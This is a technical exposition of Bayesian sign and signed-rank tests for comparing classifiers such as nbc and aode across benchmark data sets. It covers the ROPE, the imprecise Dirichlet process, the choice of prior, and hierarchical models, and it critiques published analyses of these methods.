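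The posterior mean equals Wilcoxon's normalised statistic, but unlike in the correlated t-test, the posterior probability does not equal one minus the p-value. For the four differences, the one-sided p-value is 5/16, so one minus the p-value is 0.69, while the posterior probability is 0.79. The two also differed when Benavoli and colleagues compared two variants of the tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier on 70 data sets. The one-sided p-value was 0.79, so one minus the p-value was 0.21, while the posterior probability of the alternative hypothesis was 0.26 as s approached zero. The same paper shows that the distributions used to compute the p-value and the posterior probability converge in large samples if the null hypothesis is true.

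The frequentist and Bayesian tests differ most when one algorithm wins every time. If all four differences were positive, the one-sided p-value would be 1/16, but θ would be 1 in every draw, so the Bayesian test would give a probability of 1 that this algorithm is better. Adding a pseudo-observation at zero with s = 0.5 does not change this, because θ is then 1 − w₀²/2, which is never below one half. Without a ROPE, the test gives a probability of 1 even after a win on a single data set, which is not credible. With a ROPE of one point, a lead of five points on a single data set gives a probability of 0.84, which is still very high for one observation.

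### Two layers of probability

Benavoli and colleagues compare θ to the bias of a coin. Each draw from the posterior is a coin, and the test counts how many of the sampled coins favour one side. θ is a probability that describes how results vary from one data set to another, while the posterior describes how uncertain the analyst is about θ.

The probability that algorithm A wins on a new data set can be far from the probability that A is better, as an example from baycomp's introduction for beginners shows. A beats B on 30 of 50 data sets, so its probability of winning on a new one is about 0.6. According to the introduction, most draws will be close to 0.6, and the share above 0.5 gives the probability that A is better. Its example count is 27,000 out of 50,000 draws, or 0.54, but the sign test would give about 0.92 for 30 wins and 20 losses. With 300 wins and 200 losses, the share would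 be practically 1, yet A would still lose on two out of five new data sets.

For nbc and aode without a ROPE, θ favoured aode in all 150,000 draws, so the probability that aode is better is practically 1. This agrees with the p-value of about one in a million. The average of θ in aode's favour is 0.88.

With a ROPE of one point, the signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.897 for aode, 0.103 for practical equivalence and 0.000 for nbc. None of these reaches the threshold of the 0.95 rule, so no decision is made. The table also lists the expected values of the three probabilities and the results of the sign test, all computed with s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0.

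| | aode practically better | Equivalent | nbc practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test, expected value | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Sign test, probability of being the largest | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Signed-rank test, expected value | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Signed-rank test, probability of being the largest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The two tests favor different conclusions because the sign test considers the difference on a single data set, while the signed-rank test considers the average difference over two. On a single data set, a negligible difference is slightly more common than a practical advantage for aode. When two data sets are averaged, one large lead for aode can produce a practical advantage in many pairs. For example, its 16.9-point lead puts the average outside the ROPE whichever data set it is paired with. The baycomp documentation page *Classes with tests* has a milder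 case, a comparison of nbc with the decision tree j48, where the probability of equivalence is 0.137 in the sign test and 0.007 in the signed-rank test.

Only the sign test strictly gives a prediction for the next data set, although Benavoli and colleagues describe the signed-rank test that way. In the signed-rank test, θ₋, θ₀ and θ₊ refer to the average of two new data sets. The expected values in the sign test suit someone who will use an algorithm on one task and wants to know how often it will have a practical advantage. The signed-rank test is more suitable if large gains should be able to make up for small losses.

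In either test, an output of "0.95 for rope" means that θ₀ was larger than both θ₋ and θ₊ in 95% of the draws. It is not the probability that the overall mean difference is small. Suppose two algorithms tie on 80 data sets and the new one loses by 20 points on another 20. With a ROPE of one point, the signed-rank test gives a probability of more than 0.98 for practical equivalence, even though the mean difference is −4 points.

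*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), a review for researchers who compare optimisation algorithms, describes the sign test's three quantities as the probabilities that "the mean difference between algorithms" lies in each interval. The tutorial has similar wording, but there the mean difference is the average over cross-validation folds on one data set. A reader could easily take "mean difference" to be the average over all data sets.

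An analyst can calculate a probability for the overall mean from the same posterior by taking the weighted mean of the differences in each draw. For nbc and aode, the probability that this mean lies within one point of zero is about 0.01. With the same scores, prior and ROPE, the probability of practical equivalence is therefore 0.01, 0.10 or 0.69, depending on whether the analyst considers the overall mean, the average of two data sets or a single data set.

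### The triangle plot

Because θ₋, θ₀ and θ₊ add up to one, Benavoli and colleagues plot each draw as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for aode, the ROPE and nbc. A draw in which aode is certain to be practically better lies in aode's corner, and a draw with three equal probabilities lies at the centre. Lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides divide the triangle into three regions, and the share of points in each region is the test's probability for that region. For nbc and aode, the points lie close to the side between aode and the ROPE, and about nine tenths of them are in aode's region.

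The plot contains information that the three reported numbers leave out. A cloud close to aode's corner means aode almost always has a practical advantage. A small cloud just inside aode's region can give the same reported probability, even though aode then has a practical advantage only slightly more often than not.

The tutorial gives two conflicting definitions of the three regions. Its formula assigns a draw to aode if θ₋ is at least as large as both θ₀ and θ₊. Its verbal definition requires aode to be more probable than the other two together, which would mean θ₋ must be above one half. The lines in the triangle match the formula, as does baycomp's code, which picks the largest of the three probabilities in each draw. scmamp documents the same rule, and verona uses it.

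Without a ROPE, the largest-probability rule and a majority rule give the same result, because the larger of two probabilities is always at least one half. With a ROPE, the choice of rule can change the result considerably. In the sign test for nbc and aode, the largest-of-three rule gives 0.31 for aode and 0.69 for equivalence. Requiring a majority would lower these to 0.19 and 0.53, and more than a quarter of the draws would have no majority. The software uses the largest-of-three rule, so a draw can count in favour of aode even if θ₋ is barely above one third. A statement such as "aode is practically better with a probability of 0.90" therefore does not imply that aode is practically better on most data sets.

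Users also need to check which algorithm each side of the output stands for. *Module signrank*, a notebook that accompanies an earlier version of the bayesiantests code, repeats the comparison with a default prior strength of 0.6 and obtains 0.88 for one classifier and 0.12 for equivalence. It then gives 0.88 as the probability that aode performs worse than naive Bayes, when it is the probability that aode performs better. Users can quickly catch such a mistake by comparing the direction of the result with the average scores.

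### Asymmetric differences

The Bayesian test estimates the distribution of the differences from the data, whatever its shape, and derives θ from that estimate. Unlike Wilcoxon's test, it does not assume that the differences are symmetric around zero.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a mixture of two uniform distributions. With probability w = 0.46514, the difference comes from a uniform distribution between 1 and 5. Otherwise it comes from a uniform distribution between −12 and 5. If both differences come from the first distribution, their sum is always positive. If one comes from each, the sum is positive with probability 8/17, and if both come from the second, with probability 0.173. Therefore

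θ = w² + 2w(1 − w) · 8/17 + (1 − w)² · 0.173 = 0.500.

The median of this mixture is still positive. The article gives it as 1, but the stated distributions give about 1.6. If these are differences in percentage points, the first algorithm wins on 62% of data sets, but the second is 0.5 points more accurate on average because the first algorithm's losses can be large. Neither algorithm is ahead when they are compared by θ.

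According to Benavoli and colleagues, Wilcoxon's test at the 5% level rejects its null hypothesis for this mixture in 6.5% of large samples. That is too often if the null hypothesis is that θ is one half. The test also hardly ever detects that the median differs from zero, if that is the hypothesis being tested, and collecting more data does not help. The Bayesian test is calibrated for θ in large samples, so it gives a probability above 0.95 for the first algorithm in about 5% of them.

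The excess over 5% is small in this example, so it is weak evidence that the symmetry assumption causes many false rejections in practice. The example is more useful as a warning about what θ measures. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that neither classifier is preferable, but this holds only if θ is the criterion. The second algorithm is better for a user who wants the highest average accuracy, and the first for one who wants to win as often as possible.

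Dropping the assumption of symmetry also does not turn the signed-rank test into a test of the median. In the earlier example of an algorithm with 27 narrow wins and 27 heavy losses, Wilcoxon's p-value was 0.002, and the Bayesian test similarly gives a probability of more than 0.99 that θ favours the other algorithm. This conclusion about θ is correct, since a heavy loss outweighs a narrow win in every pair, but it does not mean that the algorithm loses on most data sets.

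### Other Bayesian signed-rank tests

At least two other methods are also called the "Bayesian signed-rank test". They use different models and can give different answers, so researchers should report which one they used.

van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test*, assume that the observed signed ranks are a crude record of hidden values that follow a normal distribution with mean δ and variance 1. The variance is fixed because ranks contain no information about it. δ is thus an effect size in standard deviations. The analyst simulates the posterior by repeating three steps:

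1. Draw new hidden values from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that their order matches that of the observed signed ranks.
2. Draw δ from its distribution given these values.
3. Draw the variance of the normal prior on δ, which in effect gives δ a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

The main output is a Bayes factor that compares the hypothesis δ = 0 with the hypothesis that δ follows the Cauchy prior. It equals the prior density at zero divided by the posterior density at zero. The DP test makes no such comparison because it does not treat exact equality as a separate hypothesis.

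Van Doorn and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination of three effect sizes, three sample sizes and several distributions. Their rank-based test generally produced Bayes factors similar to those of a Bayesian t-test, though evidence for a real difference accumulated somewhat faster with the t-test. When the data came from a Cauchy distribution, the t-test greatly overestimated the variance and could no longer detect differences, while the rank-based test was unaffected. The statistics program JASP uses their method, according to a reply in the forum thread *Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test in R*.

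They also applied it to the seizure counts of 31 epilepsy patients before and during treatment with the drug progabide. A Bayesian t-test gave a Bayes factor of about 0.2 in favour of an effect for the raw counts, but 2.95 for their logarithms. The rank-based test gave 2.5 in favour of no effect, which van Doorn and colleagues consider almost uninformative.

They add that the result would be the same for the logarithms, since the test is invariant under such transformations. That is true of the sign test but not, in general, of a signed-rank test, because transforming the scores can change which of two differences is larger. Suppose that algorithm A reaches 60% where B reaches 64%, and 99% where B reaches 98%. A's loss is larger than its win in percentage points, but its win is larger in log-odds, where the differences are −0.17 and +0.70. The result of the DP signed-rank test also depends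 on the scale of the scores, so an analyst should choose that scale before looking at the results.

The R package DFBA implements a third method, which R. A. Chechile proposed in 2018. The method estimates φ, the probability that a difference is positive. For a given φ, each rank from 1 to n independently receives a plus sign with probability φ, and the likelihood is the probability of obtaining the observed rank sum. The software estimates this likelihood for 200 values of φ, simulating 30,000 sets of signs for each. With more than 24 non-zero differences, it uses a Beta distribution as an approximation instead.

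For −2, −1, 4 and 5, only two sets of ranks add up to 7, namely 3 + 4 and 1 + 2 + 4. Their probabilities are φ²(1 − φ)² and φ³(1 − φ), so the likelihood is their sum, φ²(1 − φ). With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(3, 2), and the probability that φ exceeds one half is 0.69, compared with 0.79 for θ in the DP test.

DFBA's *Repeated-Measures Test (Wilcoxon Signed-Ranks Test)* defines φ as the "population proportion of positive differences". This is correct only if large and small differences are equally likely to be positive, because the model gives every rank the same chance of a plus sign. The example with 27 narrow wins and 27 heavy losses violates this assumption. Its rank sum of 378 gives φ a posterior mean of 0.26 and a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.40, even though half of the observed differences are positive. The DP test avoids this error because it estimates signs and sizes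 together.

DFBA's documentation also compares the method with a t-test on 30 simulated pairs from a skewed distribution. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.06, while the posterior probability that φ exceeds one half is 0.955. The documentation concludes that the Bayesian test found strong evidence the t-test missed, but this compares a two-sided p-value with a one-sided posterior probability. The t-test's one-sided p-value is 0.03, which corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.97 under a flat prior, so the t-test provides slightly stronger evidence than the Bayesian signed-rank test in this example.

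The meaning of a ROPE also depends on the method. The R function *wilcoxon test b*, which builds on DFBA, defines its ROPE on the proportion of positive differences, with a default width of ±0.05. Two algorithms that each win about half the time can fall inside this ROPE even if they differ by 20 points on every data set. In the DP tests, the ROPE is an interval of score differences, so none of these results would count as equivalent in the sign test. The signed-rank test would still usually indicate practical equivalence, because a 20-point win and a 20-point loss average to zero, which puts about half of all pairs inside the ROPE and about a quarter on each side.

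## Choosing the prior and admitting ignorance

The DP tests of nbc and aode used a prior strength of 0.5 and a pseudo-observation at zero, and neither value came from the data. An analyst who has no idea which algorithm is better could reduce the prior strength almost to zero, or use a set of priors and check whether they all lead to the same conclusion. The choice of prior rarely matters with 54 data sets, but it can decide the outcome with five or ten.

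### A prior strength near zero

The prior of the Bayesian bootstrap depends on the base distribution G0, although the method looks neutral because its posterior does not. When s is tiny, two differences are almost certainly identical, so their sum is positive whenever the first one is. The prior mean of θ, the probability of a positive sum, therefore equals the probability that G0 gives to a positive difference. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an ignorant analyst has no reason to choose any particular value for this prior mean.

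Rubin objected that the Bayesian bootstrap rules out new extremes. An analyst could respond by manually assigning them a probability of 1/(n + 1), but Benavoli and colleagues object in their article on the IDP that the results then depend on which value receives this probability. For nbc and aode, putting 1/55 of the probability on nbc's largest lead, 4.4 points, gives a mean difference of −1.8 points, while putting it on a lead of 50 points gives −1.0.

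*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* notes that the Bayesian version of the Friedman test, which compares several algorithms, has to invert a covariance matrix and becomes numerically unstable as s approaches zero.

### A pseudo-observation at zero

Placing z₀ at zero with a small positive s treats the two algorithms alike, and software has adopted this as the standard choice. The signed-rank function in scmamp uses s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0 unless the user changes them. jMetal, a Python package for optimisation algorithms, also has a default strength of 0.5 in its sign test and places the pseudo-observation in the ROPE. (Its documentation gives the default place as "left", but the code uses "rope".)

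This prior favors neither algorithm, but it does favor equivalence over a difference, because all its probability lies inside the ROPE. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* makes the same objection to the corresponding prior for several algorithms, arguing that it is not uninformative because it assumes equal performance.

Suppose that aode has a practical advantage over nbc on three of five data sets and that the other two differences lie inside the ROPE. With s near zero, the sign test gives a probability of 0.69 that an advantage for aode is more common than equivalence. With s = 0.5, the prior counts as half a data set, and the choice of z₀ changes this probability by 17 percentage points, from 0.59 with z₀ in the ROPE to 0.76 with z₀ on aode's side.

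A prior that favours equivalence is a sensible precaution when researchers want to show that their new algorithm is better, because it makes the claim harder to establish, but it is a poor choice when they want to show that an algorithm that needs less computation is just as good.

### Walley's case for a set of priors

The statistician Peter Walley argued that no single prior can represent ignorance. A uniform prior over wins and losses gives a win an expected probability of 1/2. A uniform prior over wins, losses and ties gives it 1/3, even though the analyst has learned nothing more about the algorithms. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) likewise concludes that a coherent model of prior ignorance needs imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single values.

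If the set contained every possible prior, we could learn nothing from the data. It would include a prior that puts all its probability on A winning 1% of its disagreements with B, and another that puts all its probability on 99%. No mixture of wins and losses can change either prior, so the posterior range would be as wide as the prior range.

Walley's compromise, called near-ignorance, fixes the strength of the priors and leaves their means free. For predictor A's seven wins in ten disagreements with B, the set contains all Beta priors with parameters st and s(1 − t), where the mean t can be anything between 0 and 1. Before the data, the probability that A wins the next disagreement therefore ranges from 0 to 1. After m wins in n disagreements, it ranges from

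m/(s + n) to (m + s)/(s + n).

With s = 1, that is 0.64 to 0.73. Each further disagreement narrows the range.

The imprecise Dirichlet process (IDP) extends this idea to whole distributions. It is the set of all DP priors with a fixed strength s and any base distribution G0. Except for impossible and certain events, the prior probability of any set of possible differences ranges from 0 to 1, and the posterior range has a width of s/(s + n). With s = 1, the chance that nbc's lead on a new data set will exceed 4.4 points ranges from 0 to 1/55, while the Bayesian bootstrap gives 0. The upper end is Rubin's 1/(n + 1), and the analyst does not have to decide how large the new lead might be.

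The IDP is less helpful for averages, because a base distribution can put all its mass on the most extreme possible value. Accuracy differences can be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so with s = 0.5 the posterior mean difference between nbc and aode ranges from −2.8 to −1.0 points, even with 54 data sets. For a measure with no natural limits, such as running time, the range would be infinite. Signs and ranks do not have this problem, so they suit the IDP well. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Tests Based on the Imprecise Dirichlet Process*, Mangili, Benavoli and colleagues list IDP versions of the sign, signed-rank, rank-sum and Friedman tests and of Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation.

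### Lower and upper results in the signed-rank test

In the signed-rank test without a ROPE, the two extreme priors are easy to find. The posterior mean of θ is lowest if z₀ is so negative that its sum with any observed difference is negative. It is highest if z₀ is so positive that every such sum is positive. With t for Wilcoxon's rank sum, and assuming no ties, the two means are

lower: 2t / ((s + n)(s + n + 1)),

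upper: (2t + s² + 2ns + s) / ((s + n)(s + n + 1)).

The extra terms in the upper mean come from the pairs that include z₀. Its pairs with the n observed differences contribute 2ns, and its pair with itself contributes s² + s.

For the differences −2, −1, 4 and 5, t is 7. With s = 0.5, the denominator is 4.5 · 5.5 = 24.75, so the lower mean is 14/24.75 = 0.566 and the upper mean is 18.75/24.75 = 0.758. The other two approaches give values in between, 0.700 for the Bayesian bootstrap and 0.662 for a pseudo-observation at zero.

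The test requires the posterior probability that θ exceeds one half. The same two positions of z₀ give the lower and upper limits of this probability, so the analyst simulates the Dirichlet weights once for each position. In this example the limits are 0.61 and 0.87.

### Indeterminate verdicts

Suppose that missing a real improvement costs 1 and falsely declaring one costs c. Declaring the first algorithm better then has the lower expected loss if the probability that it is better exceeds c/(1 + c). With a set of priors, there are three possible verdicts:

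- If the lower probability exceeds the threshold, the analyst declares the first algorithm better.
- If the upper probability is below the threshold, the analyst makes no such declaration.
- If the threshold lies between them, the best decision depends on the prior, and the result is indeterminate.

The four differences can produce all three outcomes, depending on how bad a false declaration is compared with a missed improvement. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and every prior in the set justifies declaring the first algorithm better. If a false declaration is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, which lies between the lowest and highest probabilities, 0.61 and 0.87, so the result is indeterminate. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95, and no prior in the set justifies a declaration.

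An indeterminate result, where the decision depends on the prior, differs from "no decision" under the 0.95 rule, where no probability is high enough under the one prior chosen. A result can be quite uncertain without being indeterminate. When Benavoli and colleagues compared two variants of tree-augmented naive Bayes on 70 data sets, the probability that one was better than the other ranged from 0.23 to 0.30 across the priors. Which variant is better remains uncertain, but all the priors lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5 or above.

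### The choice of s

The analyst still has to choose s, and a larger value makes indeterminate results more common. The limits for a small s always lie within those for a larger one, so a result that is indeterminate at one strength stays indeterminate at every higher strength. Benavoli and colleagues choose the value that halves the imprecision after a single observation. Before any data, the lower and upper means of θ are 0 and 1. After one observation, the gap between them is (s² + 3s)/((s + 1)(s + 2)). Setting this to one half gives

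s² + 3s − 2 = 0, so s = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.56.

They call the rule a subjective but reasonable compromise. A prior strength near zero makes the test overconfident, like the Bayesian bootstrap, while a large one leaves too many comparisons undecided.

The rule also gives different strengths for different tests. For the rank-sum test, which compares two independent samples, Benavoli and colleagues obtain s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For the probability of a win, where the gap after one observation is s/(s + 1), the rule gives s = 1. An analyst who ran a sign test and a signed-rank test on the same scores would thus use priors of different strengths, despite having the same knowledge in both cases.

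A small change in s can change the conclusion. If an algorithm wins on all six data sets, the lower probability that it is better is 0.954 with s = 0.5 and 0.946 with s = 0.56. At a threshold of 0.95, the algorithm is declared better with s = 0.5, but the result is indeterminate with s = 0.56.

Some empirical evidence supports strengths in this range. Benavoli and colleagues simulated the rank-sum test for two equal populations, with 20 observations from each and a threshold of 0.9. They tossed a coin whenever the IDP was indeterminate and measured the error rate of the resulting decisions, which fell as s rose to 0.2 and increased again above 0.5. But the simulation covered only one sample size and one threshold, and a good strength for equal populations may not be good for unequal ones.

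Walley's approach therefore still requires a subjective choice, but of one number rather than a whole distribution. It also shows when the remaining choices matter. The priors in the set differ only in their base distribution, however. They all treat the data sets as independent draws from one population, so a biased choice of benchmarks can mislead the test even when all the priors lead to the same conclusion.

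### Sensitivity with 54 data sets and with five

In their tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues checked how much the position of z₀ affects ten comparisons of five classifiers on the 54 data sets. They used s = 0.5 and a ROPE of one point, and placed z₀ in turn at zero, plus infinity and minus infinity. The table shows five of the comparisons. Each difference is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's. The abbreviation hnb stands for hidden naive Bayes, another relative of nbc.

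| Comparison | Verdict | z₀ = −∞ | z₀ = 0 | z₀ = +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nbc, aode | aode practically better | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.888 |
| nbc, j48 | j48 practically better | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.734 |
| aode, j48 | aode practically better | 0.892 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| aode, hnb | practically equivalent | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.961 |
| hnb, j48gr | hnb practically better | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the position has only a minor effect. The probabilities do change little, by at most six percentage points, for nbc and j48. But the probability for hnb against j48gr crosses the 0.95 threshold. The tutorial counts this comparison as a practical advantage for hnb, whereas an analyst using the IDP would have to call it indeterminate.

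The published value for nbc and aode with z₀ = 0 looks too high. A pseudo-observation at plus infinity reduces the weights of aode and equivalence in the same proportion, so it does not affect which of the two is larger. One at zero adds more to equivalence than to aode, because 37 of the 54 differences lie within two points of zero, so it should bring aode's probability below 0.888. An approximate calculation from the 54 differences gives about 0.88. The notebook that accompanies the bayesiantests code gives the same figure with a slightly larger s. The discrepancy is small, but with a ROPE the two infinite positions do not always give the extreme results, so an analyst should also try a z₀ inside the ROPE.

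The prior has much more influence when there are fewer data sets. With s = 0.5, the base distribution has 0.9% of the posterior weight after 54 data sets, 4.8% after ten and 9.1% after five. The gap between the lower and upper means of θ is 0.02, 0.09 and 0.16 respectively.

After five wins out of five, the single-prior tests again give a probability of 1 that the winner is better, while the IDP gives a range from 0.93 to 1, which is indeterminate at a threshold of 0.95. Wilcoxon's one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which most researchers would report as significant. The IDP is the most conservative of these methods here, which is easy to justify with so few data sets.

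### Average losses in the 2014 simulation

Benavoli and colleagues compared the signed-rank version of the IDP with the Bayesian bootstrap version of the test and a one-sided Wilcoxon test that always rejected at p < 0.05. They simulated accuracies for 30 data sets. Both algorithms' accuracies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the true difference ranged from −0.07 to 0.07. The loss was 1 for a missed improvement and between 1 and 19 for a false declaration.

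| Cost of a false declaration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap version | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| Wilcoxon's test at p < 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.061 |

These figures are areas under curves that cover a range of differences 0.14 wide, although the article calls them average losses. Dividing them by 0.14 gives the loss per decision. When both kinds of error carry the same loss, the Bayesian test made the wrong decision about 18% of the time and Wilcoxon's test about 34%.

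Almost all of this advantage comes from the thresholds. The Bayesian test required a probability above 0.5 at equal costs and above 0.95 at a cost of 19, while Wilcoxon's test kept the same threshold throughout. At a cost of 19 the two thresholds correspond, and so do the losses. A calculation for an ordinary one-sided z-test on the same kind of data confirms this, because changing only the threshold reproduces the whole gap. At equal costs, the z-test's loss on the article's scale is about 0.047 if it rejects at p < 0.05 and 0.024 if it rejects at p < 0.5.

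The rank-sum simulations also support this. When Benavoli and colleagues matched the thresholds at significance levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, the classical test did about as well as the IDP with a coin toss for indeterminate cases.

The experiment is still a fair criticism of common practice. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a loss of 19 for a false positive is extreme, and they infer more typical losses from clinical trials, which usually have a significance level of 5% and a power of 80% or 90%. Such trials accept a risk of missing a real effect that is two or four times the risk of a false positive, which suggests that a false positive is two to four times as bad as a miss. (The article states this ratio the wrong way round.) A posterior probability makes it natural to adjust the threshold to the losses. Users of Wilcoxon's test could do the same, but they rarely do.

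### Random guessing in indeterminate cases

The IDP cannot improve on the Bayesian bootstrap's decisions, because the bootstrap's probability always lies between the IDP's limits, and so the two agree whenever the IDP reaches a decision. But the IDP also identifies the remaining cases as indeterminate. With a cost of 19 and a true difference of 0.05, about 16% of the simulated comparisons were indeterminate. In indeterminate cases at this cost, Wilcoxon's test rejected the null hypothesis about half the time, and Benavoli and colleagues call it a "perfect random guesser". A test that followed the IDP's decisions and otherwise tossed a coin would have had the same average loss as Wilcoxon's.

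That last finding makes sense because the two decisions have equal expected losses at the threshold, by definition, so tossing a coin between them there adds no expected loss. An indeterminate result means that the probability is near the threshold, so the coin toss adds very little.

The word "guesser" also suggests that the data don't show which algorithm is better, which is true at equal costs but not at a cost of 19. At equal costs, neither algorithm is clearly ahead in the indeterminate cases. At a cost of 19, one algorithm is ahead by a margin that gives a p-value of about 0.05. If all the simulated true differences are equally common, an algorithm with such a lead really is better about 93% of the time. Only the outcome of the test resembles a coin toss, because the p-value is as likely to fall just above 0.05 as just below it. An engineer who has to install one of the two algorithms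 should take the one that is ahead.

### The replicability study

The same article includes an experiment with naive Bayes and the two tree-augmented variants. Benavoli and colleagues drew 15 of the 70 data sets at random, ran the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined replicability as the probability that two such experiments reach the same conclusion. It ranges from 0.5 for random decisions to 1 for perfect agreement. The loss for a false declaration was again 19 times the loss for a missed improvement.

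| | Naive Bayes and one variant | The two variants |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon's test rejects | 87% | 6% |
| IDP indeterminate | 14% | 8% |
| Wilcoxon's replicability, IDP determinate | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Wilcoxon's replicability, IDP indeterminate | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The Bayesian bootstrap version showed almost the same drop, from 0.88 to 0.56 for the first pair and from 0.95 to 0.50 for the second. The IDP thus identifies the experiments in which the other tests could easily have given the opposite result.

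However, the replicability of 0.5 comes from comparing indeterminate experiments only with one another, and a new draw of 15 data sets would usually not be indeterminate. A researcher with an indeterminate result therefore can't treat 0.5 as the chance of repeating it. The IDP gives the same warning whether naive Bayes is compared with the first variant or the two variants are compared with each other, but a borderline rejection is much more likely to be confirmed in the first comparison. A new experiment would reject the null hypothesis 87% of the time there, and only 6% of the time for the two variants.

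### A set of priors or a reject option

An analyst could handle borderline cases more simply with a reject option, withholding judgment whenever the p-value is close to 0.05, but Benavoli and colleagues maintain that this cannot reproduce the IDP's behaviour. They found that the IDP sometimes gives a verdict when the p-value is close to 0.05 and is sometimes indeterminate when the p-value is quite far from 0.05, because its limits depend on the individual differences and not just on Wilcoxon's statistic.

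This shows that the two methods differ, but not that the IDP is better. In the same experiments, the p-values of the indeterminate cases had a median close to 0.05 and were spread almost symmetrically around it, so the IDP mostly flags the cases that a reject option would. The article does not include a direct test, which would set both methods to return no decision equally often and compare their losses on the remaining cases.

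In principle, the IDP has one clear advantage over a reject option. A reject option requires the analyst to decide how close to 0.05 is too close, and that margin should change with the number of data sets. The IDP's indeterminate zone follows from s and shrinks automatically as data sets are added. The zone also has a definite meaning, because the best decision within it depends on a prior that nobody can justify. With either method, the practical response to an undecided result is to run the algorithms on more data sets.

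### Near-ignorance and measurement error

All these results treat the score differences as exact. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* is about the harder case where the variable of interest is latent, meaning that it can't be observed directly. The true difference between two algorithms on a data set is latent because cross-validation only estimates it.

Suppose that cross-validation gives the wrong winner on 1% of data sets. A near-ignorant set includes priors that assign a probability close to one to the hypothesis that aode is never truly better than nbc. If the results were free of error, a single win for aode would refute this hypothesis. With errors, even 44 wins are possible if the hypothesis is true, though extremely improbable. For any results, the set contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh them. The lower limit for aode's share of true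 wins therefore stays at zero, and by the same reasoning the upper limit stays at one, however many data sets are used.

The IDP tests avoid this only because they concern the distribution of measured averages, not of true differences. An analyst who wants to allow for the error in each average cannot remain nearly ignorant and must make stronger assumptions about how the true differences vary between data sets.

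## Hierarchical models for many data sets

A hierarchical model accounts for the measurement error in each data set's average by assuming that the true differences come from a common distribution. The signed-rank tests, both Wilcoxon's and the DP version, ignore this error. In the running example, nbc's accuracy averages 5.6 points below aode's on *squash-unstored* and 1.9 points below on *anneal*. The first difference counts for more in the ranking, although its standard error is about 5.7 points, compared with 0.55 for the second. As Benavoli and colleagues note, the tests discard the standard deviation of the cross-validation results and the correlation between them, which together determine how reliable each average is.

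### Counting probable wins

*Bayesian Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms on Single and Multiple Datasets* (Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand, 2012) was an early attempt to include this uncertainty. It treats the comparison on each data set as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a biased coin, in which an algorithm's probability of winning is the posterior probability that it is better on that data set. The number of wins follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, a version of the binomial in which every toss can have a different probability. In the paper's experiments, this test was more reliable than the sign test and Wilcoxon's test.

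Corani and Benavoli objected that Lacoste's probabilities assume a single test set per data set, whereas cross-validation produces many correlated ones. They kept the Poisson-binomial distribution but took the probabilities from the Bayesian correlated t-test. For example, the probability that aode is more accurate than nbc is 0.9997 on *anneal*, 0.976 on *hepatitis* and 0.835 on *squash-unstored*. Adding the probabilities of the combinations in which aode wins at least twice gives a probability of 0.996 that it is more accurate on most of the three data sets.

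In Corani and Benavoli's simulations, this test was less powerful than the signed-rank test after one run of cross-validation, but generally more powerful after ten. The signed-rank test had about the same power in both cases because it does not take into account that ten runs give more precise averages.

In their 2017 tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that Lacoste's conclusions apply only to the data sets at hand and not to the population they came from. Corani and colleagues extend the objection to the 2015 version. Suppose cross-validation had no error, and aode won on two data sets and lost on one. The Poisson-binomial model would give probability 1 that aode is better on most of the three. But three data sets are weak evidence about any others. With a uniform prior on the share of all data sets that aode wins, the probability that this share exceeds one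 half is only 0.69.

### The levels of the model

The model that Corani and colleagues propose instead has three levels:

1. On data set i, the cross-validation differences follow a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. This is the model of the correlated t-test, with the same rule of thumb for ρ.
2. The true mean differences μᵢ are draws from a Student distribution with centre μ₀, scale σ₀ and ν degrees of freedom. This distribution describes the population of data sets.
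3. The unknowns μ₀, σ₀ and ν have priors of their own, called hyperpriors.

Each data set has its own σᵢ, so the model can give some averages more weight than others. The second level uses a Student distribution because its tails can be heavy. When ν is small, a few data sets with extreme differences, such as the one where aode leads by 16.9 points, have less influence on the estimated centre. When ν is above 30, the distribution is practically normal.

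The prior for μ₀ is uniform between −1 and 1, which covers every possible difference in accuracy. The prior for σ₀ is uniform between zero and 1,000 times the standard deviation of the observed averages. For nbc and aode that upper limit is 3,300 points, which is impossibly large but does no harm with so many data sets. Corani and colleagues obtained the same posterior when they divided the limit by ten. The σᵢ have a similar uniform prior, and its limit made no difference either.

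The prior for ν matters more. Two earlier proposals were Gamma distributions with means of 29 and 20, under which ν has a probability of 0.64 and 0.80, respectively, of being below 30. Corani and colleagues had no strong reason to prefer either, so they also treated the two parameters of the Gamma distribution as unknown, giving one a uniform prior between 0.5 and 5 and the other a uniform prior between 0.05 and 0.15. This allows prior means for ν from about 3 to 100.

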